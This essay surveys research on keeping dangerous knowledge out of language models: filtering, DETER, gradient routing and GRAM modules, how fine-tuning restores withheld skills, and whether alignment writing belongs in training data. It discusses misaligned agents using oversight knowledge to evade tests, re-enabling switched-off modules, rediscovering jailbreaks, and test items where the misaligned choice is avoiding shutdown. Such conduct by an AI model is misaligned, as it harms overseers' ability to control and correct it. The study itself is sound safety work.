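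The clearest measurements of recovery come from further training. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal to their chess models, the models learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed. Including some preparatory training that contained none of the missing examples raises the figure to between 3% and 7.5%.

To test whether the models were simply quick learners, the researchers created a control rule by scrambling which moves counted as correct replies. An untrained model learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast. The chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule, so most of the saving in data came from what they already knew about chess. A 7-billion-parameter language model regained Rust, a programming language that the researchers had mostly removed from its training text, in the same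 way.

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the missing viral proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance in models of every size but made them slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took at most 20 hours to fine-tune on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost less than $80. This doesn't include the work of finding suitable data, but most protein sequences are already in public databases.

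The two studies seem to disagree about larger models, but they measured recovery against different targets. Marosi and Antal found that a missing skill takes less data to regain as models improve, while Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery takes more data and costs more as models grow. The chess models had to reach a fixed level of skill, whereas each protein model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and the larger unfiltered models were better. Larger protein models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, but they had a larger gap to close. An attacker only needs a model skilled enough to cause harm, not one that matches an unfiltered model, so the fixed level seems more relevant to misuse.

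Researchers have also tried to restore missing knowledge to Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2025) improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been, so the experiment can't show what share of the lost ability came back. Scale AI, which tested Evo 2 with Princeton University and other partners, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the filtered model and that common techniques can recover it.

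These results look worse for filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological threat papers. The tests probably explain some of the difference, because the protein models had to predict sequences like the ones they had just trained on, while the language models had to answer questions about specific facts. Protein data also comes in one standard format, but an attacker who wants to teach a language model about weapons has to collect and check text from many places. Computing costs don't explain the difference, because Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one fine-tuning attack on a language model at about $50. Neither biological model is a good guide to how easily a research agent could regain knowledge from ordinary prose.

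### When the extra training data is harmless

An attacker may not need the withheld text. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), open-weight models became better at harmful chemistry tasks after training on a stronger model's answers about harmless chemistry. In the main comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model closed about 39% of its gap to the stronger model. It closed 71% of the same gap when the harmless answers came from a newer and more capable model. Training on subjects further from the harmful tasks helped much less.

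The open-weight models had not been through a special weapons filter for this experiment, so the training may have partly brought out knowledge they already had. The scores came from an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 88% of the comparisons they checked but caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted in other answers.

Even so, the result shows how much harmful and legitimate chemistry overlap. To block this kind of gain completely, a developer would have to withhold a lot of chemistry that students and manufacturers need. The protein study found a similar effect on a smaller scale: training a filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins also improved its predictions for viral ones. Methods of attacking and defending AI models overlap at least as much as harmful and legitimate chemistry do, so an agent trained further in defence would probably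 get better at attack too.

### Making the knowledge harder to relearn

Filtering only keeps a model from seeing certain text. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, also trains the model to be bad at predicting that text while pretraining is still going on. In their tests on medicine, they first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, with θ for the model's parameters and η for the learning rate:

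ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the prediction error on the remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + *c*η × (gradient of the prediction error on medical text)

The gradient points in the direction that increases the error fastest. The ordinary step therefore reduces errors on the text the developer wants to keep, and the suppression step increases errors on medical text. The number *c* sets how strong the suppression is.

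The table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo the effect of each method.

**Fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text, in millions of tokens**

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
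| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The largest DETER model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover the withheld knowledge as a model trained with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Unlearning after pretraining added little, which fits Rathi and Radford's finding that the effects of filtering last longer than those of unlearning. General ability hardly declined, but ability in biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, declined somewhat more than under document filtering.

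But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text, roughly 15 to 20 books, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Every model in the experiment caught up with the unfiltered one. The 20-fold figure also applies only to predicting medical papers. On medical questions, the DETER models stayed behind those with document filtering throughout the attack, but their lead over token filtering disappeared by the end.

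These counts are also not comparable to the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. A small model can quickly learn to predict the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which is much easier than answering questions about biological threats.

Glarou and Jaggi list other limits. They pretrained each model only once, used slightly different settings for the largest model, and did not try every kind of attack. It is also unknown whether the trend continues in models with more than a billion parameters or applies to knowledge that is actually dangerous.

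DETER would also make labelling errors more damaging. If the classifier mislabelled an alignment paper as an attack manual, the training program could make the model worse at predicting the paper instead of just leaving it out. A developer using DETER against attacks on AI models would need a much better classifier than the ones described so far.

### Information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer most questions about a dangerous paper when the prompt included its abstract. Some researchers find this ability to use information in the prompt useful enough to design models around it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the pretraining corpus, so that the model stores few facts about them and relies on the evidence it is given.

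How well this route works depends on the quality of the supplied material. Zhao and colleagues also gave their models hints about the missing algorithms. A general hint about the approach raised the two reasoning models' average success rates only from 30% to 39% and from 35% to 41%. Step-by-step explanations in plain language raised both rates to about 73%, and each model solved all 20 problems at least once. One model never found Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply large tables of numbers, without an explanation, but succeeded in 88% of its attempts when given one.

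Models have more trouble when they must work out the pattern themselves. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests them on messy material from everyday life, models often relied on superficial cues and missed hidden relationships. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even leading reasoning models only partly succeeded at inferring a new structure from their prompt and using it in another task. Many still did much better than open-weight models.

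A model may therefore need more than a folder of loosely related documents to recover a missing skill, but clear instructions are often enough. Papers on attacking AI models are usually closer to instructions, because their writers want other researchers to be able to reproduce the results.

### Open weights, monitored services and research agents

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all three routes, and the developer cannot monitor how the model is used or withdraw it afterwards. Further training is the main threat. Filtering and DETER can raise its cost. A thousandfold increase over the cost in the protein study would bring it to about $80,000, which would stop most individuals but few governments or large criminal groups.

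An attacker may still fail if the model is not capable enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used its own advanced training methods to try to make its larger open-weight model dangerous, and that the model stayed below the company's "High" level for biology, chemistry and computer security. OpenAI was assessing its own model, and the result is weak evidence about later, stronger models, especially if Marosi and Antal are right that missing skills become easier to add as models improve.

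In a monitored service, the company keeps the parameters, so users can't retrain the model unless the company offers fine-tuning. They can still put documents in the prompt, but the company can scan both those documents and the model's output. Out-of-context reasoning is harder to monitor because the intermediate steps never appear as text, but the company can check the final answer, and filtering the training data makes a correct answer less likely. The chemistry result is a harder problem for the company, because the service's harmless answers can improve an open-weight model that somebody else controls.

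A research agent with search tools may have all three routes available, because its job is to read papers, reason about them for hours and test its ideas on other models. The automated researchers that worked on sycophancy and jailbreaks also trained models, so a misaligned agent with the same tools might be able to train a model on whatever it had found. Removing jailbreak papers from such an agent's pretraining corpus would probably delay it no longer than it takes to find and read them. Cutting off its internet access would stop it from finding them online, but an agent that can still experiment on other models could rediscover some of the attacks by trial and error. Filtering is better suited to information about biological weapons, because most alignment projects give an agent no reason to search for papers about pathogens and no laboratory to test its guesses.

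## Can one model keep harmful knowledge in a part that can be switched off?

The simplest way to give different users different knowledge is to train a separate filtered model for each kind of user. A vetted biosecurity laboratory would get a model that had learned virology, while the public would get one that had not. An alignment research agent might get a third, trained on papers about jailbreaks but not pathogens. But each version needs its own training run, and training several frontier models this way would cost too much.

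Researchers have tried to get the same result from a single training run. They train one model on all the data and confine its knowledge of each dangerous subject to a small group of parameters. The developer can then delete that group, or switch it off for users who should not have that knowledge.

### How gradient routing works

Ordinary training uses gradients to update every parameter, so what the model learns about virology can end up anywhere in the network.

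Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the prediction alone and restricting the update. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the passage:

part *j* ← part *j* − η × *mⱼ*(*x*) × (gradient of the prediction error on passage *x* for part *j*)

Here η is the learning rate, and the mask *mⱼ*(*x*) is 1 if passage *x* may change part *j* of the network and 0 if it may not. For a virology passage, the mask is 1 for the virology module and 0 for everything else. The model can use all its general knowledge to predict the passage, but training on the passage changes only the module. After training, the developer deletes the module.

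A toy model makes the arithmetic visible. It has a core and two modules, one for virology and one for computer security, and each part holds a single number. The output for a passage is the core's number plus the number in the matching module. The correct output is 2 for ordinary text, 6 for virology and 5 for security. The core has already learned its 2, and both modules start at 0. If the error is half the squared difference between the output and the correct value, the gradient for each number is just the output minus the correct value. With a learning rate of 0.5, training on virology goes like this:

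| | Core | Virology module | Output on virology (correct value 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After one update | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After two updates | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After many updates | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Module deleted | 2 | none | 2 |

The security module reaches 3 in the same way, and deleting the virology module doesn't affect it, so the output on security stays at 5. Without the mask, the first virology passage would have moved the core from 2 to 4 and the virology module from 0 to 2. Deleting the module would then have left half of the improvement in the core. Further training on ordinary text would return this tiny core to 2, but a real core has enough parameters to store virology alongside everything else.

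Routing has two advantages over filtering out the text labelled as virology. The developer can keep a version of the model with the knowledge, and routing can help when some virology text is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that its layers pass to each other. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although nobody had routed those words. The researchers call this effect absorption. Once labelled text has made some parameters specialise in a subject, similar unlabelled text tends to change the same parameters.

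### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how far absorption can make up for bad labels. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserved one of the 32 attention heads (which move information between tokens) and 64 of the several thousand neurons in every layer for the forget domain. The training program then treated three kinds of text differently.

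| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The second rule trains the model to work without the reserved part, so deleting it later does little damage. The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also disturbed learning elsewhere. Selective Gradient Masking instead calculates all the gradients normally and sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update.

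In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and Spanish was the forget domain. The researchers hid the labels of some Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them. To measure how much Spanish got into the rest of the network, they calculated:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to predict Spanish equally well ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

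When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the part meant to hold Spanish was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But the method made the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, it was only as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through training.

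The second experiment used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topic labels that Wikipedia's classifier assigns to whole articles. An article on medicine can contain a lot of biology, so they compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general ability, the model with the deleted part was worse at biology than either filtered model. In the neighbouring subjects, it scored between the two. Using the method was equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

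The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. A model treated with a leading unlearning method, which scrambles the internal processing of unwanted text, caught up in 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325. The strictly filtered model and the one trained with Selective Gradient Masking both took 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds of all the biology in the training corpus. Selective Gradient Masking therefore resisted retraining seven times as long as unlearning did and about as long as filtering, which remains the practical upper limit.

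These models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as WMDP, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology made up almost 4% of the training text, far more than weapons material would in a real corpus. The researchers expect the method to do no better than filtering when an attacker puts the missing information in the prompt.

### GRAM: four modules in one model

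In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a larger test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added extra neurons to every layer of the model and divided them into modules, one for each subject they wanted to control. The output of these neurons is a simple sum:

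output = core(*h*) + *s*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *s*₂ × module₂(*h*) + *s*₃ × module₃(*h*) + *s*₄ × module₄(*h*)

Here *h* is the input to the layer, and each *s* is a switch, set to 1 for on and 0 for off. Settings between 0 and 1 restore part of the knowledge.

The four domains in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The researchers used Lisp for the specialised code, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private codebase. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, and on about 40 million tokens from each domain, so each domain made up only about 0.25% of the text.

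Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general-purpose parameters (the core) as frozen whenever the model learns from a dual-use passage. In the main experiment, however, the core learned from about half of the batches of dual-use text, while the matching module learned from all of them. This was a deliberate compromise. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, letting the core learn from more of the restricted text made the model better at the subjects it kept, but also left more knowledge behind when the researchers switched a module off. Training also turned on a random module during about a fifth of the batches of general text, so that the core would work equally well with modules on or off.

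The researchers scored every model with a "compute ratio", which compares it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training steps after which the ordinary model reached the same error ÷ steps in its whole training run

A score of 1 means the model predicts a type of text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

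The experiment on children's stories has the most detailed published scores. It used a model with 26 million parameters and treated four of 48 story topics as restricted. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and low-rank adapters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. A low-rank adapter is a set of extra parameters trained on top of a frozen model. It changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two much thinner tables, so it needs few parameters. Here the researchers trained the frozen model only on general text and used a separate adapter to add each restricted topic.

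**Compute ratios on children's stories**

| Method | General text | Restricted topic, kept | Restricted topic, removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performs nearly the same as filtering on every measure and uses a fifth of the training compute. In one sample, the model continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside. With the module for alien encounters on, the boy found an alien in his yard, and with the module off, he found tiny robots working in the fields.

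On the four real domains, GRAM and the adapters again performed about as well as filtering, and fine-tuning again restored most of the knowledge MaxEnt had removed. But this attack was mild, using about half a million tokens from each domain, roughly 1% of what the developer had. According to the paper, a stronger attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

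### How much knowledge the switch removes

A removed topic still scores 0.77 in the table, which seems high for knowledge that is supposed to be gone. The scores on real dual-use text are not much lower. In a single run with 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.69 on the switched-off domains, meaning it predicted virology or security papers about as well as the ordinary model did after 69% of its training.

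Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so 0.69 corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.4. Their document filter produced a 30-fold slowdown on medical text. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since one follows a single model through training and the other compares models of different sizes. Part of the gap probably arises because the GRAM experiment used little restricted text. The ordinary model trained on so few virology papers that most of its skill at predicting them must have come from general English and science, which every version keeps. The results show that GRAM can imitate filtering, but they provide little evidence about whether switching off part of the model removes the details that would matter to an attacker.

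Larger models are a better test, and the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on removed domains fell steadily as the models grew, whether the researchers used filtering, GRAM or adapters. But this ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. Resistance to fine-tuning also rose with size, but the researchers gave the attacker the same amount of text each time, which was a smaller fraction of what the larger models had missed.

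At 5 billion parameters, GRAM was unexpectedly good at virology when the virology module was on, because the researchers had changed how the program combines gradients from different batches without adjusting another setting to match. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, so it's hard to tell what the score would have been without this mismatch.

### Sixteen configurations and missing labels

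Four modules that can each be switched on or off give 16 configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. The reported tests cover six of these configurations: all modules off, each module on alone, and all four on. GRAM had never trained with all four on, but it was as good at virology in that configuration as with only the virology module on. The adapters interfered with each other when all four were on, and scores fell in every domain. A company that wanted to give an agent access to several restricted subjects would therefore have some reason to prefer GRAM, although adapters are a standard technique and would be easier to add to an existing training process.

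The other difference appeared when the researchers removed the labels from a random half of the training data. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so their core models learned from any virology in it. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text and updated the whole network, relying on absorption to move most of the virology into the virology module. With all modules switched off, the 400-million-parameter GRAM model scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. It was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

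This is the best argument for routing over filtering, because real classifiers miss many harmful documents. But the missing labels were random, unlike a real classifier's errors, and a module can't absorb a type of attack if no labelled example resembles it. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among their open questions.

### A module for attacks on AI models

None of GRAM's four domains covered knowledge of model attacks or oversight, and nobody seems to have built a module for either. We can therefore only infer what such a module would contain and how well an agent would work without it.

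A model-attack module would presumably learn from papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned training data, and from collections of successful attack prompts. GRAM's cybersecurity module already seems to hold a little of this knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* includes a sample sentence that defines the success rate of an attack that makes a model misclassify things. With the module off, the model became much worse at predicting "attack" and "misclassify", as one would hope, but also "instances", a common machine-learning term for the examples in a dataset. The researchers chose this sentence as an illustration, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that switching off a module for attacks could also remove some general AI research knowledge.

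Absorption might make this worse. It is useful when knowledge from unlabelled virology text ends up in the virology module. But the papers most similar to those on attacking models are papers on defending them, and knowledge from these could end up in the attack module too, just as Oregon followed California. An agent with that module switched off would then lose some of what it had learned about defence, even if the developer had labelled every defence paper as safe to learn from everywhere. Selective Gradient Masking might reduce the loss, because text labelled as safe never updates the reserved part.

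Some knowledge about oversight would be easier to isolate in a module than the rest. The general principles, such as hiding test data or measuring how often a monitor misses something, are common in statistics and machine learning, and no small module could hold all of them. A company's own monitoring code, detection thresholds and incident reports are better suited to a module because the company can find and label them reliably, and few other texts teach the same facts. The Lisp code that stood in for a private codebase was similar. Isolating these documents may be the most promising use of a module for a developer worried about misalignment, since it could hide the details of the safeguards from an agent that still understands how safeguards work.

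Switching off a module would affect some alignment projects more than others. An interpretability agent could probably do most of its work without the attack module, but an agent that defends against jailbreaks could not. The automated researchers also used knowledge of attacks when they worked on other faults, so switching off the module might hinder that work too. A company could keep the weapons modules off for every research agent and turn on the attack module only for projects that need it. Fewer agents would then have knowledge of attacks, but those agents would also be working on the defences.

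Switching a module off is also a weaker safeguard than deleting it. The company would still have a complete copy of the model, and an agent with access to the weights or to the program that serves them might be able to turn the module back on, so the company would have to protect the switch as carefully as the weights.

### From a text predictor to a research agent

All of this assumes that the modules survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues do not yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow requests (instruction tuning). A research agent needs a great deal of later training, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between the modules and the core. If the agent practised jailbreak research with its attack module on, and training updated the whole network, some of what it learned would end up in the core.

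A developer could extend routing to these later stages. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes routing into adapters on already trained models. These models had up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the monitors that supplied the labels had systematic blind spots, which are closer to real classifier errors than random gaps are. But the work covers removing unintended behaviour, and it doesn't establish whether modules formed in pretraining would stay separate.

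GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic says "we're not sure it ever will be." Adding it to a full-scale training process would take a lot of engineering. Anthropic also says that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### If a model can work out what is missing

A reader of an online copy of the GRAM announcement asked whether modules will still be useful once models can keep learning after release and rederive whatever they lack. The reply was that data filtering faces the same question, and that both remain useful. If a capable model could derive dangerous instructions from a large amount of virology in its prompt, a company that runs the model as a service can monitor the prompt and intervene before the model answers. Rederiving the knowledge also takes more work than recalling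 it, since the model may first have to process millions of tokens of virology.

This is a good reply for biological weapons and monitored services. It is less convincing for an alignment research agent, because the agent's normal work includes reading long papers about attacks, and a monitor would have trouble telling that research from preparation for an attack. An agent could also rediscover many jailbreaks by trial and error. The reply deals with information in the prompt, but the reader also asked about continual learning, which changes the model's parameters. A developer might route new knowledge into the modules as the model learned it, but would need a classifier to label everything the model learned while working.

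One advantage of modules for open-weight models is that a developer can delete them before publishing the parameters, so nobody can switch them back on. Anthropic set out its position on open weights in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The company said it had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and named modular training as a possible way to make open ones safer.

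Anthropic sells access to closed models and helped develop GRAM, so it isn't a neutral judge of either. But its proposal to test each model before release fits the evidence. Once the developer deletes its modules, a model is at best about as safe as a filtered one, and anyone who downloads it can still train it on the missing text. A useful test would therefore have to include that retraining, with far more than the half a million tokens per domain that the GRAM researchers allowed their attacker.

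## Should alignment research itself be kept out of training data?

Alignment researchers publish most of their work online, in papers, essays and forum threads, so a language model trained on web text learns from it. This helps if the model is going to do alignment research. But some researchers want developers to keep this work out of the pretraining corpus, because training on it might make a misaligned system harder to catch, or make misalignment more likely.

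Alignment papers describe how to oversee AI systems. An AI system could use that knowledge to improve a test or to prepare for one, so a misaligned system trained on these papers could be harder to catch.

Alignment texts also portray AI systems as misaligned. A model learns from its corpus what an "AI assistant" is like before anyone trains it to be one. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the examples of chatbots in the corpus overwhelmingly show aligned behaviour, but experts write at length about chatbots' vulnerability to jailbreaks and, less often, about reward hacking and power-seeking. A model told to play an assistant could therefore assume the character is sincerely aligned or deceptively misaligned. Both characters would behave the same way during alignment training, so the training couldn't correct a wrong choice. Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment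 for the idea that texts about misaligned AI systems make real ones less aligned.

These are different problems, because oversight knowledge affects what a model can do and the portrayals affect how it tends to behave. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works well on precise knowledge and poorly on general tendencies. If so, removing alignment texts should do more to keep a model ignorant of its tests than to make it well behaved.

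### Removing everything, then adding it back

Beren Millidge argued for removal in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. To deceive its overseers, a misaligned system would need to know that it was a model in training, roughly how it was being trained, how deployment would differ, and what behaviour people expected of it. Knowing what methods exist for inspecting it would also help. Millidge thought a model could piece most of this together from the internet but almost certainly could not derive it from scratch.

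The crudest version of Millidge's proposal was to exclude LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which host much of the discussion, as well as similar sites and all machine-learning preprints. He guessed that excluding the two forums and the preprints would remove about 80% of the relevant material. Some writers already put a canary string in their posts, a unique code that lets developers find and exclude a document, but Millidge thought this relied too much on individual authors. A commenter objected that excluding entire sites was too broad and suggested using a language model to look for a narrow set of topics, such as how developers will test AI systems for deception. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

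Millidge answered four objections. The most important one for an alignment research agent is that such an agent needs to have read alignment research. He replied that this matters only to people who plan to use AI systems for alignment, and that even they could add the knowledge later. A developer would first pretrain a model without the alignment texts and test it for safety with whatever tools were available. If convinced that the model was safe, the developer would then fine-tune it on alignment research and monitor that process closely. Even then, the developer would withhold some information from the model, including the exact protocols for testing it.

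Another objection to removing machine-learning papers is that they may improve a model's general reasoning, as computer code seems to. Millidge doubted that losing the forums would matter, since they hold so little text, but was less sure about the papers. If the loss proved too great, he suggested training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment texts, which might also mislead a misaligned system. But *Deep Ignorance* later found that training on false documents about biological threats gave little protection. A research agent that had learned false results about alignment would also be bad at alignment research.

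Some developers might object that they are running out of good text. Millidge gave this little weight, because alignment writing is a tiny fraction of a corpus of trillions of tokens and developers already discard copyrighted and sexual material for reasons less important than safety. The last objection was that a filter will miss some documents and a superintelligent system could infer what it removed. He conceded this might be true, but thought nobody knew, and that filtering took little enough effort to be worth trying anyway.

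Later experiments make the staged plan look more practical than it did when Millidge proposed it. Fine-tuning restores withheld knowledge with little training, and Marosi and Antal's chess models regained a missing skill with a small fraction of the usual data. This ease of retraining is a serious weakness when an attacker does the fine-tuning, but developers need it for the last step of Millidge's plan.

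The test before fine-tuning is less reassuring, because it would show how a model behaves when it knows little about oversight, and the deployed model would know a lot more. The developer would have to test the model again after fine-tuning, when it would have read about tests. The earlier result couldn't certify the later model, but it would still be useful, because faults may be easier to find in a model that doesn't know what its examiners are looking for.

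Removing all machine-learning research also seems to give up much more than removing the forums would. The automated researchers relied mainly on general AI research knowledge that Opus 4.8 had presumably learned in training. Teaching a model an entire technical field after pretraining takes much more work than teaching it one rule of chess. Millidge's reply that the first objection concerns only one approach to alignment is much less convincing now that developers use AI systems for major parts of their safety work.

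### The argument for leaving it in

In an online discussion about whether alignment researchers should keep their ideas private, one participant argued that it is usually good for alignment work to end up in training data, because it can make AI systems better at alignment research relative to their ability to advance AI capabilities. The participant admitted that it can also help a system understand deception, which makes the question tricky.

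This argument works only if alignment texts contain something that ordinary machine-learning papers lack, and they probably do. A paper on how models flatter their users is of limited use to someone who only wants to raise a model's mathematics scores, but an agent working on sycophancy would have to rediscover the results without it. General training techniques such as preference optimisation don't count, because an agent could learn them from papers that never mention alignment. The differential benefit therefore probably comes from knowledge of particular faults, failed remedies and open problems. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit.

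Another participant thought the question unimportant, because a system capable of taking over the world could come up with the ideas itself, and a small amount of training text would not change its motives if it strongly wanted to take over. The texts might matter more for an intermediate system, smart enough to interfere with its own training but not to foresee everything that could go wrong. A third participant pointed out that the differential benefit applies only to models that will do or support alignment work. By this argument, a company that trains a separate model for customer service gains nothing from including the alignment literature in that model's training data.

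### What happens when a model reads about misaligned AI

*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested self-fulfilling misalignment directly. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in their training data about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable descriptions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These documents showed AI systems choosing misaligned actions in one model's data and aligned actions in the other's.

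The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action always has a practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, interviews and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the blog and interview questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

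**How often each model chose the misaligned action before assistant training, in per cent**

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A model trained with both did about as well as one trained with the good examples alone, so a developer who adds them may have little reason to filter too. Tice and colleagues suggest that the good examples helped more because many of them show an AI system considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems making high-stakes decisions.

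The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked between the two actions at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. These averages could hide strong preferences that vary by question, or neither model may have had much of a preference. On the textbook questions, the added bad examples made no difference.

The filter was also far broader than Millidge's. It removed news stories, product reviews and science fiction along with research, so the improvement from 45% to 31% can't be credited to removing alignment papers. It might come mostly from removing stories about killer robots. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 processors, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and don't know how much the scores would vary between identical runs.

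They then gave all four models the same further training, using about two million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. The differences shrank but did not disappear. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. It also did better than the filtered model.

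The model that read bad examples throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make it easier to train away later, much as some toxic text made models easier to steer away from toxic language. Timing seems to matter, since adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining left the finished model more misaligned. Good examples still worked well when added late. After post-training, models that had read them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had read them only in the last 1% of pretraining.

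On seven general tests, the finished models averaged 0.49 without filtering, 0.48 with it, and 0.45 to 0.47 with good examples added. None of the tests involved alignment research. The filter was meant to preserve basic knowledge of AI, but a model that had read nothing about reward hacking or deception would presumably need a lot of extra reading before it could study them.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's co-authors and the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, doesn't expect to recommend that developers filter out discussion of AI, even though the filter lowered the misalignment scores. He thinks filtering would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which would harm automated alignment research and make the models worse advisers to policymakers and members of the public who ask about the risks of superintelligence. Because good examples worked better than filtering, he sees little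 reason to accept these losses. His argument is persuasive, and it applies to ordinary users as well as researchers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI systems could deceive people should not get a confident answer from a model that has never read about the possibility.

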